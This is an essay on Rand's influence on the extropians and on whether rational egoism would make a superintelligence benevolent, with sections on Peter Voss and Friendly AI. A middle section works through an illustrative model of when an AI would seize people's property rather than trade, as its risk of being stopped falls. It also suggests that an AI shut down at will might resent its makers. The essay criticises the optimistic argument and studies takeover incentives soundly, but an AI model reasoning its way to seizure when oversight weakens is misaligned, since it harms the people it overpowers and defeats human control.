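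The philosopher Karl Popper thought of rationalism as a readiness to listen to criticism and learn from experience, but he didn't believe that anyone could justify this attitude by argument. His student William Warren Bartley suggested giving up the demand for justification altogether. According to Bartley, a rational person keeps every belief open to criticism and regards none as finally justified. For example, a woman who believes a bridge is safe doesn't have to prove it. She should ask what would show that it wasn't, and be willing to change her mind.

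Ust (1999), in *Comments on the FAQ*, reproduces an explanation of pancritical rationalism written for extropians. On that account, a person starts by guessing at the simplest principles, such as non-contradiction, tests them by any other available means of criticism, and then uses those that survive to test more complicated ideas. Pancritical rationalism can meet its own standard because people can criticize it too.

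This is a serious departure from Rand. She began with axioms, such as "existence exists." For More, even the principle of non-contradiction is a conjecture that has so far stood up to criticism. Rand also arranged values in a hierarchy with life at the base. In his 1997 post about vampires, More said he wasn't certain that any values were truly fundamental. Those that seem fundamental might just be the ones held most firmly in place by a network of other values.

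If that is right, even people with very different basic values might be open to argument, as More went on to suggest. This is hard to reconcile with his remark in the same post that he couldn't argue with someone who didn't value survival and flourishing. Perhaps he meant that he would have nothing to appeal to at first, but might find a connection with something else the person valued.

The idea had critics on the list and outside it. Gregor Houston objected in 1997 that one can criticize rationality only by using rationality, which seemed circular to him. Ust argued in *Comments on the FAQ* that being open to criticism was still a foundation, since it served as the standard for judging beliefs. Cannon thought that a critic still has to trust that meaning is possible and that criticism will be productive. He called this trust faith but did not mean dogma, so his disagreement with More is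 partly about the meaning of "faith".

Ust's objection is the most interesting, because a pancritical rationalist does have a standard. But one can use a standard without claiming to have proved it, and More said explicitly that someone might show that his own position had to place something beyond criticism, though he doubted anyone would.

Rand didn't accept that her philosophy could become a dogma. When *Playboy* asked her about it in 1964, she said that people who tried to apply Objectivism unthinkingly would find that they couldn't, and would have to think or give it up. Max More evidently believed that many of them held on to it without thinking.

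Objectivists disagreed about whether their philosophy could change. The Atlas Society's *Chapter 5 of The Contested Legacy of Ayn Rand* sets out Kelley's view that Objectivism is an open system, which can grow as a science does as long as its essential tenets remain. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's heir, replied that every philosophy is "immutable", although people can find new applications for it. More (2000), in *Rationalism*, told a member who had brought up *The Ayn Rand Cult* that the criticism applied mainly to devotees of the official movement and less to Kelley's followers. Yet even Kelley didn't think an Objectivist could revise the essential tenets and remain one. More described his own Principles as continuing to evolve, and Curt Adams reminded the list in 2001 that extropians didn't swear to them.

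### The quarrel over Rand in 2002

Broderick returned to the subject in June 2002. He had called himself an interested bystander, not an extropian, and somebody asked what was stopping him from joining. He hinted at the reason by pointing to a member named Olga, who had just noticed Rand's name among the recommended books in the list's new guidelines.

More asked him which part of Rand's philosophy he despised: "her rationalism", her views against religion, her realism, her optimism or her defense of freedom. More admitted that he found quite a few Objectivists obnoxious, rigid and narrow, and thought this came partly from Rand's own style. But he said intelligent people should be able to separate a writer's ideas from her personality and her followers. He added that he would have recommended the early Marx on the liberation of the person if he had read him.

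More's list of things to admire in Rand left out egoism and the derivation of values from life, though he had defended a version of that derivation five years before. He may have left them out because he was arguing with someone who already disliked Rand. Still, the ideas he did list were the parts of her philosophy that he thought a reasonable critic would find hardest to reject, and all of them could have come from other thinkers.

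Broderick quoted Olga's description of Rand's world as one "without children, without shades of grey". He then turned More's question back on him, asking which part of the Book of Mormon he despised, whether the emphasis on family and loyalty, the optimism, or the "unabashed capitalist zeal". If Rand had valid ideas, Broderick wanted them recommended as philosophy or sociology, not as "agitprop comic strips".

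More called this a "well-aimed riposte", but answered that the Book of Mormon was based entirely on irrationality and so was flawed at its foundation in a way that Rand's thought was not. He held reason, realism, independence and integrity "very close". He said that Rand had helped him, but that there might be better introductions to these ideas, not necessarily Objectivist ones. In another reply, More mostly agreed with Broderick about Rand's shortcomings and was willing to replace her with writers she had influenced.

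Ust thought *Atlas Shrugged* belonged on the list because it was about a rational system of values, even if Rand hadn't succeeded in building one. Its heroes prize rationality, productiveness, life, activity and nonconformity, which he considered extropian values too. But he didn't like the novel, which he found far too long, with too many speeches.

Broderick's comparison was partly a joke, but it was apt. Someone can find a few congenial themes in almost any large body of thought without having got them from it. More's statement that Rand had helped him is better evidence of influence than the overlap in values that Ust described.

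### What the extropians took from Rand

Later writers have usually paired Rand with Nietzsche. Goertzel said More's creed could be described, roughly, as a mix of Rand's individualist opposition to the state and Nietzsche's rejection of ordinary morality. He reports that *Extropy* 10 equated the ideal extropian with Nietzsche's Übermensch, a superior person who has overcome human limits. More had also written that this person would not be a plunderer and would "exude benevolence" from an excess of health and self-confidence.

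In the mid-1990s, Goertzel suggested on the list that compassion was a universal principle, necessary for the evolution of cultures and societies. The replies included "some impassioned Ayn Rand-ish refutations", and then people returned to their earlier discussion. This suggests that some members used her ideas to argue about morality as well as politics, though it is the recollection of one disappointed participant. Goertzel also believed that extropians regarded morals as relative to biology and culture. That is only partly true of More, who thought that what is right depends on the nature of the being, as the vampires show, but that a culture could be plainly wrong about it.

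Ben Murnane, in a 2018 book about Rand and the posthuman, argues that she "strongly impacted Extropianism" by venerating capitalism and the productive individual. He also discusses Nietzsche, whom Rand read in her youth. Some of the likeness between her heroes and the ideal extropian may therefore come from Nietzsche's influence on both.

Stolyarov, who had argued that an immortal being could have values, made the strongest case that the two philosophies belong together. In *The Objectivist-Extropian Synthesis* (2004), published in The Rational Argumentator, he matches the seven principles of More's later version with Rand's ideas. He pairs perpetual progress with her virtue of productiveness, practical optimism with pride, and the open society with laissez-faire capitalism. He reasons that if a person's own life is his ultimate value, death from aging is the greatest obstacle to it. He gives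 the example of someone who reads a book every day for a hundred years and finishes only 36,500 of the 100,000 in his local library.

The matches between More and Rand are often good, but Stolyarov also claims that More, like Rand, based the defense of capitalism on holding one's own life as the ultimate value. The passages he quotes from More don't support this. In them, More recommends optimism, honesty, benevolence and living by one's own judgment, but he doesn't rank a person's own life above everything else. Stolyarov notes that More didn't consider the Principles a self-contained system, and he adds a foundation More had left out by offering Objectivism as a way to defend them "on the most fundamental moral levels".

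He also complains that adherents of the two philosophies too often thought them incompatible. Some Objectivists believed that human nature included a limited lifespan. Mark Plus, a member of the Immortality Institute, accused Objectivists of organizing their lives around "heroism", self-esteem and romantic love instead of trying to survive. The charge is odd because Rand treated life as the standard of value, but it may fairly describe her novels.

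Rand contributed most clearly to the extropian picture of an admirable person as someone who thinks independently, takes responsibility, dislikes dogma and expects to succeed. More said that she had helped him and that he held several of these ideals very close. The extropians' rejection of coercion also fits Rand's views, but the movement had so many other libertarian sources that she may have had little influence on that position.

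Rand's rational egoism is much harder to find. Version 2.6 assumes that people will run their own lives, but it doesn't say that they ought to act only in their own interest. It recommends "a cooperative and benevolent attitude" towards everyone who respects other people's rights, and supports this partly with game theory. More also didn't keep Rand's axioms or her confidence that the essentials of her philosophy were settled.

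More kept the idea that facts can tell people how to live, provided they want to live and be happy. He thought this was enough for human beings because nearly all of them want both, but he did not assume that AIs would.

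## Why would a rational mind be benevolent if Rand were right?

Max More thought that AIs with very different motivations might rightly follow a different morality from ours. Someone who accepted more of Rand's philosophy than he did could have been more hopeful. She believed that reason shows people how to stay alive and also why they shouldn't rob or enslave one another. If she was right, the same reasoning might restrain a machine that reasons better than we do. The argument would go roughly like this:

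1. Values are facts about what a living being needs.
2. Reason can discover those facts.
3. A rational mind acts on what it discovers.
4. What it discovers forbids it to prey on others.
5. This still holds when the mind is far more powerful than the others.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have written it out in full. Rand defended versions of the first four steps for human beings, and the fifth extends them to very unequal minds.

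If the first step is true, despite the objections to deriving values from life, and the machine counts as alive, then the second step is fairly easy to accept, because a superintelligence should be very good at working out what keeps it alive. But it would be learning what is good for itself. People would benefit only if it acted on what it learned, and only if what it learned gave it a reason to leave them alone.

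### Does a rational mind do what it knows to be right?

Rand expected thought to govern action because she believed that a person's desires come from his judgments about what is good, so correcting a judgment should eventually correct the desire. In her 1962 essay *The "Conflicts" of Men's Interests*, she writes that a rational man never treats "because I want it" as a good enough reason. He waits until he can say, "I want it because it is right." Rand's rational man works to keep what he wants consistent with what he knows, two things that Nick Bostrom would later separate.

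Rand uses "rational" to describe how someone uses his mind, not how powerful it is. She writes in *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961) that people are always "free to think or to evade that effort." She compares the mind to a machine without a spark plug, which each person has to start and keep running by his own will. When she discusses productive work, she says that a person's degree of ability isn't what matters morally. A slow mechanic who faces every fact about an engine is more rational in this sense than a genius who avoids facts he doesn't want to know.

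*Atlas Shrugged* has a genius of this kind in Robert Stadler, a great physicist who once taught John Galt. He lends his name to a government institute, avoids asking what it does with his discoveries, and ends up publicly endorsing a weapon of mass destruction that the institute built from them. His intelligence doesn't prevent this, and it probably helps him find excuses.

People can also know what they value and still fail to act on it. In an April 1961 letter answering the philosopher John Hospers's questions about Objectivism, Rand (1961, *To John Hospers*) describes a man who can swim but panics and lets his wife drown, then spends his life in lonely misery. She condemns him for "treason to his own values". He already knew what his wife meant to him.

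So even on Rand's view, intelligence doesn't guarantee virtue. If a superintelligence can choose whether to think, it can evade facts as Stadler does. If it can't choose, because its design makes it follow the evidence everywhere, it will be more reliable than any human being. But that reliability would be due to its designers, who would also have to make sure it acts on its conclusions.

A defender of the argument could reply that a "rational mind" means one that never evades and always acts on what it finds. The third step is then true by definition, but nobody can assume that a superintelligence will have a rational mind just because it is good at mathematics or engineering.

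### Trade, force and the harmony of interests

A mind that always acted on its own rational interests would be safe to live with only if those interests never required it to harm anyone. Rand believed they never do, and told an audience in 1961 that "the rational interests of men do not clash." One of her biographers calls this thesis eccentric, but Roderick Long points out in a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound that for two thousand years, from Socrates to the medieval Scholastics, nearly every major moral philosopher shared it.

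Rand's test case is two men who apply for the same job. One will lose, so their interests seem to conflict. She answers that the loser has overlooked four things, which she labels reality, context, responsibility and effort. Wanting the job doesn't prove that he deserves it or that it would be good for him. A firm that could never find more than one applicant for a job would have to close, so over a lifetime he gains from the competition he lost today. He also has a responsibility to consider what makes jobs possible before he demands one. And if the employer chose rationally, the winner earned the job and took nothing that belonged to the loser.

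Rand says much the same about two men in love with one woman. The woman's feelings for one man aren't taken from the other, who could never have had what his rival earned.

The point about competition is good, but it shows only that both applicants benefit from having a labor market. They still have opposite interests in who gets this job, especially if the loser will be out of work for a year. Rand would say that the loser needs a job but not this particular one, and that there is no such thing as an "only chance". That is reasonable advice for a carpenter in a prosperous city, but it doesn't help two patients who both need the last dose of a drug.

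Rand would probably call the drug case an emergency. She complained to Hospers that altruists were always deriving moral rules from lifeboat situations, when "men do not live in life-boats". But people and machines might compete for land and electricity for centuries, and that would be a normal condition of life. Rand was right that people can produce more wealth, so one person's gain needn't be another's loss, but it is harder to produce more land.

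Another problem is that Rand limits the thesis to people "who do not desire the unearned". If wanting other people's property never counts as a rational interest, then by definition no rational interests clash over property. But this doesn't yet explain why a thief shouldn't want it.

Rand called her rule for dealing with other people the principle of trade. A trader earns what he gets, gives value for value, and treats others as "independent equals" rather than as masters or slaves. Both sides judge that they gain, or they wouldn't make the exchange. She also applied this to friendship and love, where people offer admiration in return for the pleasure they take in someone's character. She thought the two great benefits of living in society were trade and knowledge, since people can learn more from others than they could discover themselves in one lifetime.

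In politics, Rand applies the principle as a ban on starting physical force. No person, group or government may start it, but anyone may use force against those who do. She illustrates the difference with a holdup: the robber hopes to get rich by killing his victim, but the victim doesn't get any richer by killing the robber. She holds that starting force is wrong because it replaces the victim's judgment with a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her statement in *Atlas Shrugged* that "Force and mind are opposites".

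An egoist still needs a selfish reason to obey this ban. Rand's main reason is that anyone who lives by force depends on his victims, as the thief depends on the settler whose potatoes he steals. She told Hospers that robbery, unlike trade, is a form of dependence, and that robbing or murdering people is "neither moral nor practical".

Dependence on others can't be the whole objection to robbery, because a baker depends on his customers too. The difference may be that customers want the bakery to stay open, while victims try to get rid of the robber. Rand also described looters as people "incapable of survival" by their own efforts, but this needn't be true of a superintelligence. It might seize a town's power station once and then run it better than the town did, after which it would no longer depend on victims.

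Rand gave Hospers another reason, based on consistency. If a man values his own life because of what life is, he has to recognize that other people may value theirs on the same terms, or he contradicts himself. Huemer has a good answer. On Rand's theory, Smith's life is an end in itself for Smith, and Jones can admit this without having any reason of his own to spare Smith. If Rand meant that Smith's life is an end in itself for everybody, Jones would have a reason to promote it for its own sake, and Rand would no longer be an egoist.

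### Long lives and repeated dealings

The extropians had a more practical argument for cooperation. In version 2.6 of the Extropian Principles, More wrote that strategy, decision theory, game theory and the study of animal behavior show "the benefits of cooperation" and encourage the long-term thinking that suits people who hope to live indefinitely. He also expected longer lives to make people wiser and less reckless.

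Two merchants illustrate the basic idea. Each makes a profit of 1 a year by trading with the other, and either could cheat for a single gain of 5, which would end the trade. A merchant who is about to retire and cares only about money will be tempted to cheat, but one who expects another fifty years of trade would give up 50 by cheating to get 5.

None of this depends on deriving values from life, and it would apply to a machine with almost any long-term goal. But the honest merchant behaves well partly because his partner can stop trading with him. If he could walk into his partner's warehouse and take everything, he would have to reconsider whether honesty served his interests.

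### The prudent predator

Suppose an otherwise hard-working accountant finds a way to steal from a large company once without anyone ever detecting it. An egoist seems to have no reason to tell him not to. Critics call someone like this a prudent predator, as in Huemer's *Egoism and Prudent Predation* (2004).

Rand's warnings about looters don't settle whether a rational mind would be benevolent. If most people lived by robbery, there would soon be nothing to steal, but a few robbers could still live comfortably among many producers. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the Pharaohs, Stalin and Mao stayed in power by terror, myth and bribery, and endangered their subjects far more than themselves. It also cites Eric Mack and the British philosopher Antony Flew, who objected that staying alive may sometimes require violating another person's rights.

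Huemer objects that if egoism is true, a person who could make a net profit of ten cents by torturing and killing 500 people ought to do it. An egoist might reply that he could never profit from this. A post at Bleeding Heart Libertarians argues that showing this for *most* cases isn't enough. The egoist has no reason to spare someone who is neither useful to him nor part of his own good.

Objectivists have two main replies. The first is that people need general principles, such as honesty, because life is too complicated to work out the consequences of each act separately. Leonard Peikoff, Rand's heir, gives the example of limits on Japanese car imports. He says that politicians who dismiss principles as naive can't decide rationally whether to impose the limits, so the result is whatever deal carmakers, unions and consumer groups reach by shouting. Peikoff argues in *Why Act on Principle?*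 that people can't avoid acting on principle, because "some principle always wins", and if they don't consciously hold the right one, they will act on its opposite.

This is sensible advice for most would-be thieves, who are bad at judging what they can get away with and will sooner or later get it wrong. But "steal only when detection is practically impossible" is also a principle, and somebody could follow it consistently. The argument from principle is also weakest for a superintelligence, the kind of mind people would most like it to restrain. A superintelligence would presumably predict consequences much better than people do, so it would have less need of a simple rule against stealing.

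The other reply is that preying on people damages the predator's character. The Objective Standard's *Virtue and the Realization of Human Life* (2010) answered Long and the blogger Will Wilkinson, who had suggested that bureaucrats living on other people's taxes seem to serve their own interests very well. The article denies that virtue must be either a means to a good life or a part of one. It compares parasites to a plant sliced up for a salad, which is dead even though many of its cells are still alive. It argues that parasites may go on breathing without living a fully human life, because they lack purpose and self-esteem and worry about how long they can keep the arrangement going. To illustrate this, it compares the security of Al Capone's life with that of Thomas Edison's.

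Capone is a convenient example because he was famous for his crimes and went to prison. The careful accountant would be a harder case. A character in *Atlas Shrugged* says that a deceiver is a fool "whose source of values is the fools he succeeds in fooling", but one theft needn't become the source of all the accountant's values. The Objectivist philosopher Tara Smith also argues that dishonesty undermines self-esteem and that pretending can't change the facts. *Ayn Rand's Normative Ethics*, a review of Smith's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds her account of honesty intriguing but calls her egoistic defense of justice the most controversial part of the book.

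The Stanford Encyclopedia questions whether wrongdoing always does this psychological harm. People forget what they have done, forgive themselves, and are forgiven by others. It points out that Gail Wynand, the powerful newspaper owner in *The Fountainhead*, seems largely unaware of his own vice, although Rand's official view is that an evader's soul is in constant conflict. Doing right can also hurt a person. Henry Cameron, an honest architect in the same novel, ends up embittered.

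Guilt and anxiety are features of human psychology, and we can't assume that a machine would suffer from them. A Randian could appeal instead to the flourishing reading, on which a thief is worse off even if he feels wonderful. But this would protect people only if it were also true of the machine and the machine cared about living well in that sense. In the abstract of *Is Benevolent Egoism Coherent?*, Huemer says that Rand's arguments against sacrificing other people all rely either on implausible factual assumptions or on assumptions that conflict with egoism. The argument from character seems to rely on one or the other, depending on which version she uses.

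### What changes when one side is much stronger

A simple calculation shows why power matters. Suppose an AI trades with a town and gains 1 a year from it. Next year's gain counts for slightly less than this year's, because the AI multiplies it by a discount factor of 0.99, and it multiplies by 0.99 again for each further year. If the trade never ends, it is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100

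The AI could instead seize the town's property, which is worth 120 to it. The danger is that somebody will stop it and it will lose the rest of its future, worth 1,000. If the probability of this is *p*, seizure is worth 120 − 1,000*p*. The numbers are invented, but they show how the choice depends on the risk:

| Risk of losing its future | Expected loss | Value of seizure | Value of trade | Better for the AI |
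|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 100 | Trade |
| 2% | 20 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 0.1% | 1 | 119 | 100 | Seizure |

The AI has the same goals in every row and reasons equally well. If it becomes more powerful, it will be harder for people to stop, so it will face less risk and move down the table. Intelligence alone could have the same effect by helping it choose a safe moment to act.

Long-term thinking discourages an AI from stealing things that it will use up, but it makes lasting assets more attractive to seize. With a discount factor of 0.999, the trade is worth 1,000, and the AI would be foolish to give that up for a single haul of 120. This supports More's remark about long lives. But suppose the AI can seize a power station that will bring in 1.2 a year forever. The station is worth 120 at the original discount factor and 1,200 at the new one. The rest of the AI's future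 also becomes ten times more valuable, so a 0.1% risk now reduces the value of seizure by 10. Seizure is then worth 1,190, which is still more than trade.

A Randian would reject several parts of this model, starting with the 120. Rand thought that getting something doesn't make it good for the person who gets it, and on the flourishing reading, loot is never a real gain. She would also object to recalculating whether to be honest every time the risk changes. The model also assumes that the town's property will keep its value after the AI takes it. Rand believed that wealth comes from people's minds, and that people can't be forced to think. If the town's engineers stop inventing things, the AI will have destroyed a source of future wealth.

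The argument about the engineers is the most persuasive, because it gives even a ruthless AI a reason to leave creative people free. But it applies only while they can do something the AI can't do for itself with fewer resources. The claim that loot is never a gain would be enough on its own, but only for an AI that already accepted Rand's idea of a good life. For the argument about acting on principle to work, the AI would need a reason to prefer "never seize" to "seize when the risk is below 2%".

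Rand's view of ability further weakens the case that a rational mind would be benevolent. In *Atlas Shrugged* she describes a pyramid in which the most intelligent people contribute the most to everyone below them. Long quotes her as saying that the man at the bottom "contributes nothing to those above him". Long thinks this is false of real businesses, where the people at the bottom often carry their bosses. But if Rand were right, a superintelligence at the top would lose nothing if it stopped trading with the people at the bottom.

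Economists would say she underestimated what weaker partners can offer. Suppose that in one day an AI can make 100 computer chips or install 100 solar panels, while a human technician can make one chip or install ten panels. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up making a whole chip for each panel it installs, while the technician gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI gives the technician half a chip for each panel she installs, both gain.

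This is the theory of comparative advantage, and it means that a huge difference in ability doesn't by itself make trade pointless. But the theory compares trading with leaving each other alone. It doesn't show that the AI would do better by trading with the technician than by taking her land and covering it with its own panels, and it doesn't guarantee that she will earn enough to live on. David Gauthier, who based morality on mutual advantage, accepted that his theory leaves out those with whom cooperation brings no benefit.

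Rand didn't rely on rational self-interest to keep the peace among people either. She wanted a government to protect them from physical violence, because some people choose to be irrational. A superintelligence might be stronger than any police force. It would then have a good selfish reason to refrain from taking things by force only if other machines, or many people acting together, could still make doing so dangerous.

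### Leaving people alone and caring about them

If every step of the argument works, the machine would not rob, enslave or kill people. But "benevolent" usually also means helping people, and Rand's ethics gives little reason to expect the machine to do that.

Rand told Hospers that people should rescue a stranger from a fire or a shipwreck if the risk to themselves is small. If the man in the next apartment is sick and starving, a neighbor who can afford it might bring him food, but needn't support him from then on. She didn't consider poverty and ignorance emergencies, and thought people had to overcome them by their own efforts. She also thought it was immoral for a doctor to spend most of his time treating patients without payment. By that standard, a superintelligence that devoted itself to curing human diseases for free would be acting immorally, though it could sell the cures or give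 some to people it particularly liked.

Even when the machine helped, it might do so for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why we shouldn't spitefully step on somebody's gouty toes. Rand has to answer that being spiteful and unjust is bad for *us*. But stepping on his toes would be neither spiteful nor unjust if it didn't hurt him, so his pain seems to be the real reason not to do it. A machine that spared people only for its own sake would have no reason to spare them if it concluded that hurting them didn't harm it.

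Rand insisted that a rational egoist feels good will towards other people, and she traced it to his self-esteem and self-interest. But if people enslaved him to serve their needs, she said, he would lose the basis for that good will and feel "indifference or hatred or contempt" for them. An AI that had to work for its makers without pay, and that they could shut down whenever they liked, might well think this described its own situation.

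## Who applied Rand's ideas to thinking machines?

In December 1996 a member of the extropians list stated the five-step argument without its middle steps. The member wrote that if Rand was right that reason can derive ethics from objective reality, then very intelligent robots "will reason their way into benevolence toward humans".

The writer disagreed with Rand, arguing that intelligence wasn't enough for morality and might not even be necessary for it. The writer wanted builders to give robots explicit moral codes that only their human creators could override. A robot that thought of a better code would have to persuade people to build it in. But the writer conceded too much to Rand. Even if ethics does follow from the facts, a robot using her ethics would work out what was good for itself. The safeguard also has a weakness, because a robot clever enough to improve on human morality might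 be good at persuading people of things that weren't true.

Yudkowsky answered on December 28 by quoting his reply to "a similar post", so the question of how to make machines moral had evidently come up before. Other messages on the list that connect this question with Rand are hard to find. The archive is very large and there may be more, but the idea doesn't seem to have been common among extropians. A software entrepreneur named Peter Voss came closest to holding it.

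### What Voss took from Rand

The Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Peter Voss* describes Voss as "mainly sympathetic to the philosophy of Objectivism" and says that Extropianism best embodies what he is looking for. Voss was born in Germany and moved to South Africa at twelve. He started out as an electrician, then built a software company with 400 employees. After selling it in the early 1990s, he spent five years studying intelligence, and in 2001 he founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. to build a machine that could learn as broadly as a person does. He, Goertzel and the computer scientist Shane Legg chose "artificial general intelligence" as the title of a book they were planning, and people now use its initials, AGI, for such machines.

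In June 2005 Voss gave an interview to the Atlasphere, a website for admirers of Rand's novels. A comment under *Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on a blog critical of transhumanism, quotes part of it. Voss said he had come across Rand about twelve years earlier and that it had felt like "coming home". He said she had helped him clarify his values and business ethics, and that her theory of knowledge had "inspired crucial aspects of my theory of intelligence".

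Rand held that people form a concept by noticing what several things have in common and leaving out the exact measurements. A child who has seen a few tables learns that a table has a flat top and something to hold it up, ignoring their different heights, and can then recognize tables she has never seen. Voss regards this ability to form concepts as the hallmark of intelligence. In an interview for Intel's technology podcast in about 2024, he said that a truly intelligent AI could see one picture of a giraffe and recognize the next giraffe, as a child can.

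Voss contrasted this with language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. In one method of representing words as lists of numbers, he said, "dog" ends up closer to "cat" than to "puppy", because people mention dogs and cats together more often. The example comes from an older technique that gives each word one fixed position, so it is weaker evidence about current language models, which adjust their representation of a word to the sentence around it. Still, it shows how important concepts are to Voss. The Atlas Society's *Peter Voss* mentions a white paper he co-wrote called "Concepts Is All You Need".

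This is the best-documented part of Rand's influence on him, but it concerns how a machine could think rather than what it would want.

### Can a machine choose?

Voss also noticed that Rand's philosophy seemed to rule out the machine he was trying to build. As he understood her, she believed that choices have no prior causes, so nothing that happened beforehand determines whether the settler counts her potatoes or lets her mind drift. But an ordinary computer with the same starting state and the same input will do the same thing every time. If human reasoning depends on choice in Rand's sense, such a computer can't reason as people do.

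New Ideal's *Is Free Will Magic* explains that Objectivists treat causality as a relation between what a thing is and what it does, rather than between earlier and later events. On this view, people can choose because of the kind of thing they are, so their choices don't come from nowhere or require a miracle. This defends free will for people, but it doesn't help Voss, because a computer seems to be the kind of thing that follows its program.

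Voss told the Atlasphere that a few years earlier he had spent several months writing up a way to resolve "this apparent dichotomy". Since he thought the conflict was only apparent, he was in effect a compatibilist, someone who believes that a choice can be real even if earlier events determined it. Compatibilists usually say that a choice is free if it comes from the chooser's own reasoning and different reasons would have led to a different choice. A chess program meets part of this test, because it rejects a move that would lose its queen but might have played the same move if the queen had been safe. A machine that could also examine and revise how it chooses would come closer to what people do.

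By Rand's standards, a machine that couldn't refuse to think would have no virtues, however reliable it was. A compatibilist can say that the machine does choose and so can have virtues, though its design and training would determine whether it has them.

### Why Voss expected machines to be moral

Voss (2006) discussed the morality of AGIs in a December 2005 lecture at a Florida colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons". He said he had once spent quite a bit of time on whether one could devise a moral system based on rationality. That work was partly why he believed an AGI would "inherently have many of the moral virtues that rationality brings with it". He considered virtues such as honesty and integrity "just a by-product of rationality".

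This sounds much like Rand, who treated both as parts of rationality, but Voss didn't name her in the lecture. He pointed his audience to his essay "True Morality: Rational Principles for Optimal Living", which the printed version of the lecture lists as "True Mortality". According to the Lifeboat Foundation, he uses "optimal living" to mean maximizing both the quantity and the quality of life. So he starts with both staying alive and living well, as Max More did, and doesn't try to derive one from the other.

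Voss's main argument for moral machines was that an AGI would think through the consequences of its own actions and ours. He said everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives, but people often make short-term decisions, such as starting wars, that have the opposite result. He imagined a personal AGI whispering in someone's ear, asking whether he really wanted to lose his temper. He expected people to rely on such advice until they could no longer tell their own decisions from the machine's, and thought they would be better for it.

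Foresight will improve a person's conduct if she already wants the right things. An adviser like this could help a father who keeps shouting at his daughter and regretting it, but it could also help a burglar steal more effectively. Voss came close to admitting this when he asked whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers" that make good people better and bad people worse. His argument depends mostly on the assumption that we all want everyone to live well, which is an assumption about human beings.

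Voss was also optimistic because he expected AGIs to lack the "primitive evolutionary survival instincts" that often get in the way of moral behavior. He thought they were very unlikely to desire life or liberty, because those desires come from evolution. Voss kept Rand's virtues but departed from her reasoning, in which honesty is a virtue because people need it to live. A machine that doesn't care whether it survives has one less motive for harming people, but it also lacks her reason for being honest.

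He might reply that honesty needs no such reason, because a rational mind follows the facts. That is plausible if honesty means not deceiving oneself, but a mind with accurate beliefs can still lie to other people. A sales program could have an accurate estimate of a used car's value and still invent a rival buyer to push up the price.

Voss also argued that people should fear an AGI without a mind of its own more than an AGI with one. He reasoned that a machine that is purely a tool is only as moral as its user, whereas one with its own mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". But in the version of the lecture printed in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness*, he says that an AGI will have no agenda of doing something with its life unless somebody designs it to have one. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a machine that refuses to help a burglar must have some aim the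 burglar doesn't share, even if it is only that nobody should be robbed.

Voss may have meant that an AGI would have good judgment and no ambitions, like a family doctor who has never wanted to run the hospital. But a good doctor also cares what happens to her patients. Voss accepted that the builders' purposes matter. He said that an AGI the military designed to kill enemies would presumably have a different psychology from one his own company designed to help people in their daily lives. If so, rationality isn't enough to make an AGI moral.

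He expected AGI in three to six years, and thought it would then take months to go far beyond human abilities. No such machine had appeared by the end of 2011, so his prediction about its character went untested.

### Voss and Friendly AI

In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky had helped to found, published *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length explanation of how to make an AI that would be good to people. It was the background to a set of guidelines for developers, which included design features they might soon need. Voss wrote an essay about the guidelines.

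He disagreed with them, though how far is less clear. In a May 2003 message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligence, Durant Schoon described Yudkowsky's view that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure that it could choose good values for its successors. Schoon agreed and noted that Goertzel and Voss did not. He added that the dispute might be about when to work on friendliness, not whether to. Someone who expected virtue to come with rationality would naturally be in less of a hurry, but a developer might also want to wait because there was no machine yet to make safe.

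Nine years after his Atlasphere interview, Voss was still discussing Rand, along with friendly AI and what would motivate an AGI, in an interview with Danaylov (2014), *Peter Voss on AI*. Its headline was "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!" A month later, Danaylov interviewed him again about rational ethics, free will, and "if and how higher intelligence can make us moral".

In the interview for Intel, Voss talked about rationality without drawing moral conclusions from it. He called rational thinking an evolutionary afterthought in humans and said an AI could do it much better. But it would have to learn how, and his company was teaching its system to think critically and avoid logical fallacies. If a machine has to learn even rationality from its teachers, it may well have to learn morality from them too. Voss doesn't seem to have published anything on the morality of machines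 in 2025 or 2026.

### Wright's Sophotechs

The American novelist John C. Wright imagined minds that come much closer to Rand's ideal than any human could. His Golden Age trilogy, published in 2002 and 2003, is set in a distant future where people live alongside machine intelligences called Sophotechs.

A passage in the last volume, *The Golden Transcendence*, explains how Sophotechs think. A Sophotech takes in a whole body of thought at once, which makes it extremely fast, but a single error or ambiguity anywhere stops the whole process. It cannot form self-contradictory concepts. It examines its idea of itself as strictly as any other idea, and if it finds that idea irrational, "it cannot proceed". Sophotechs have "no survival instinct to override their judgment", and they can't make up excuses to hide their real reasons from themselves.

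The hero, Phaethon, generalizes from this that a childish mind can change its beliefs on one topic and leave the rest alone. He thinks everything in a highly intelligent mind is connected, so he doesn't see how one part could change without affecting the whole.

Robert Stadler, the physicist in *Atlas Shrugged*, keeps his science and his conduct apart, which a Sophotech couldn't do. But the passage is about consistency, and a mind's goals can be consistent and still be terrible for everyone else. Consistency doesn't settle which geometry to use, either. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a flat surface and to more than that on a sphere. Both geometries are free of contradictions, so a surveyor can't choose between them by checking for contradictions.

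Rand thought that a predator contradicts himself, which would mean a Sophotech couldn't be one. Huemer denied the contradiction, and if he is right, a Sophotech could rob people and still be consistent. Making its reasoning more rigorous doesn't settle which of them is right.

The commenter on *Superlative Summary* who quoted Voss's interview then quoted this passage, using both to illustrate how far Objectivism, along with science fiction, "permeates and distorts" the way enthusiasts talk about AI. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that Wright got the idea from Rand. Another participant in the exchange said he was already well aware of Voss's "Objectivist silliness", but he mentioned only libertarian leanings when discussing Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Such leanings are much more common than a belief in Rand's ethics.

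### Similar arguments without Rand

Other people on the mailing lists reached conclusions like Voss's for different reasons. One member had said that a thousand years ago the best way to get rich was often to take another tribe's wealth. In April 2002 a member who signed as Samantha replied that the long view "always favors cooperation", and that war would look less attractive as people became more capable and had more of everything. Her argument is closer to More's remarks about game theory than to anything in Rand, and it has the same difficulty with very unequal partners.

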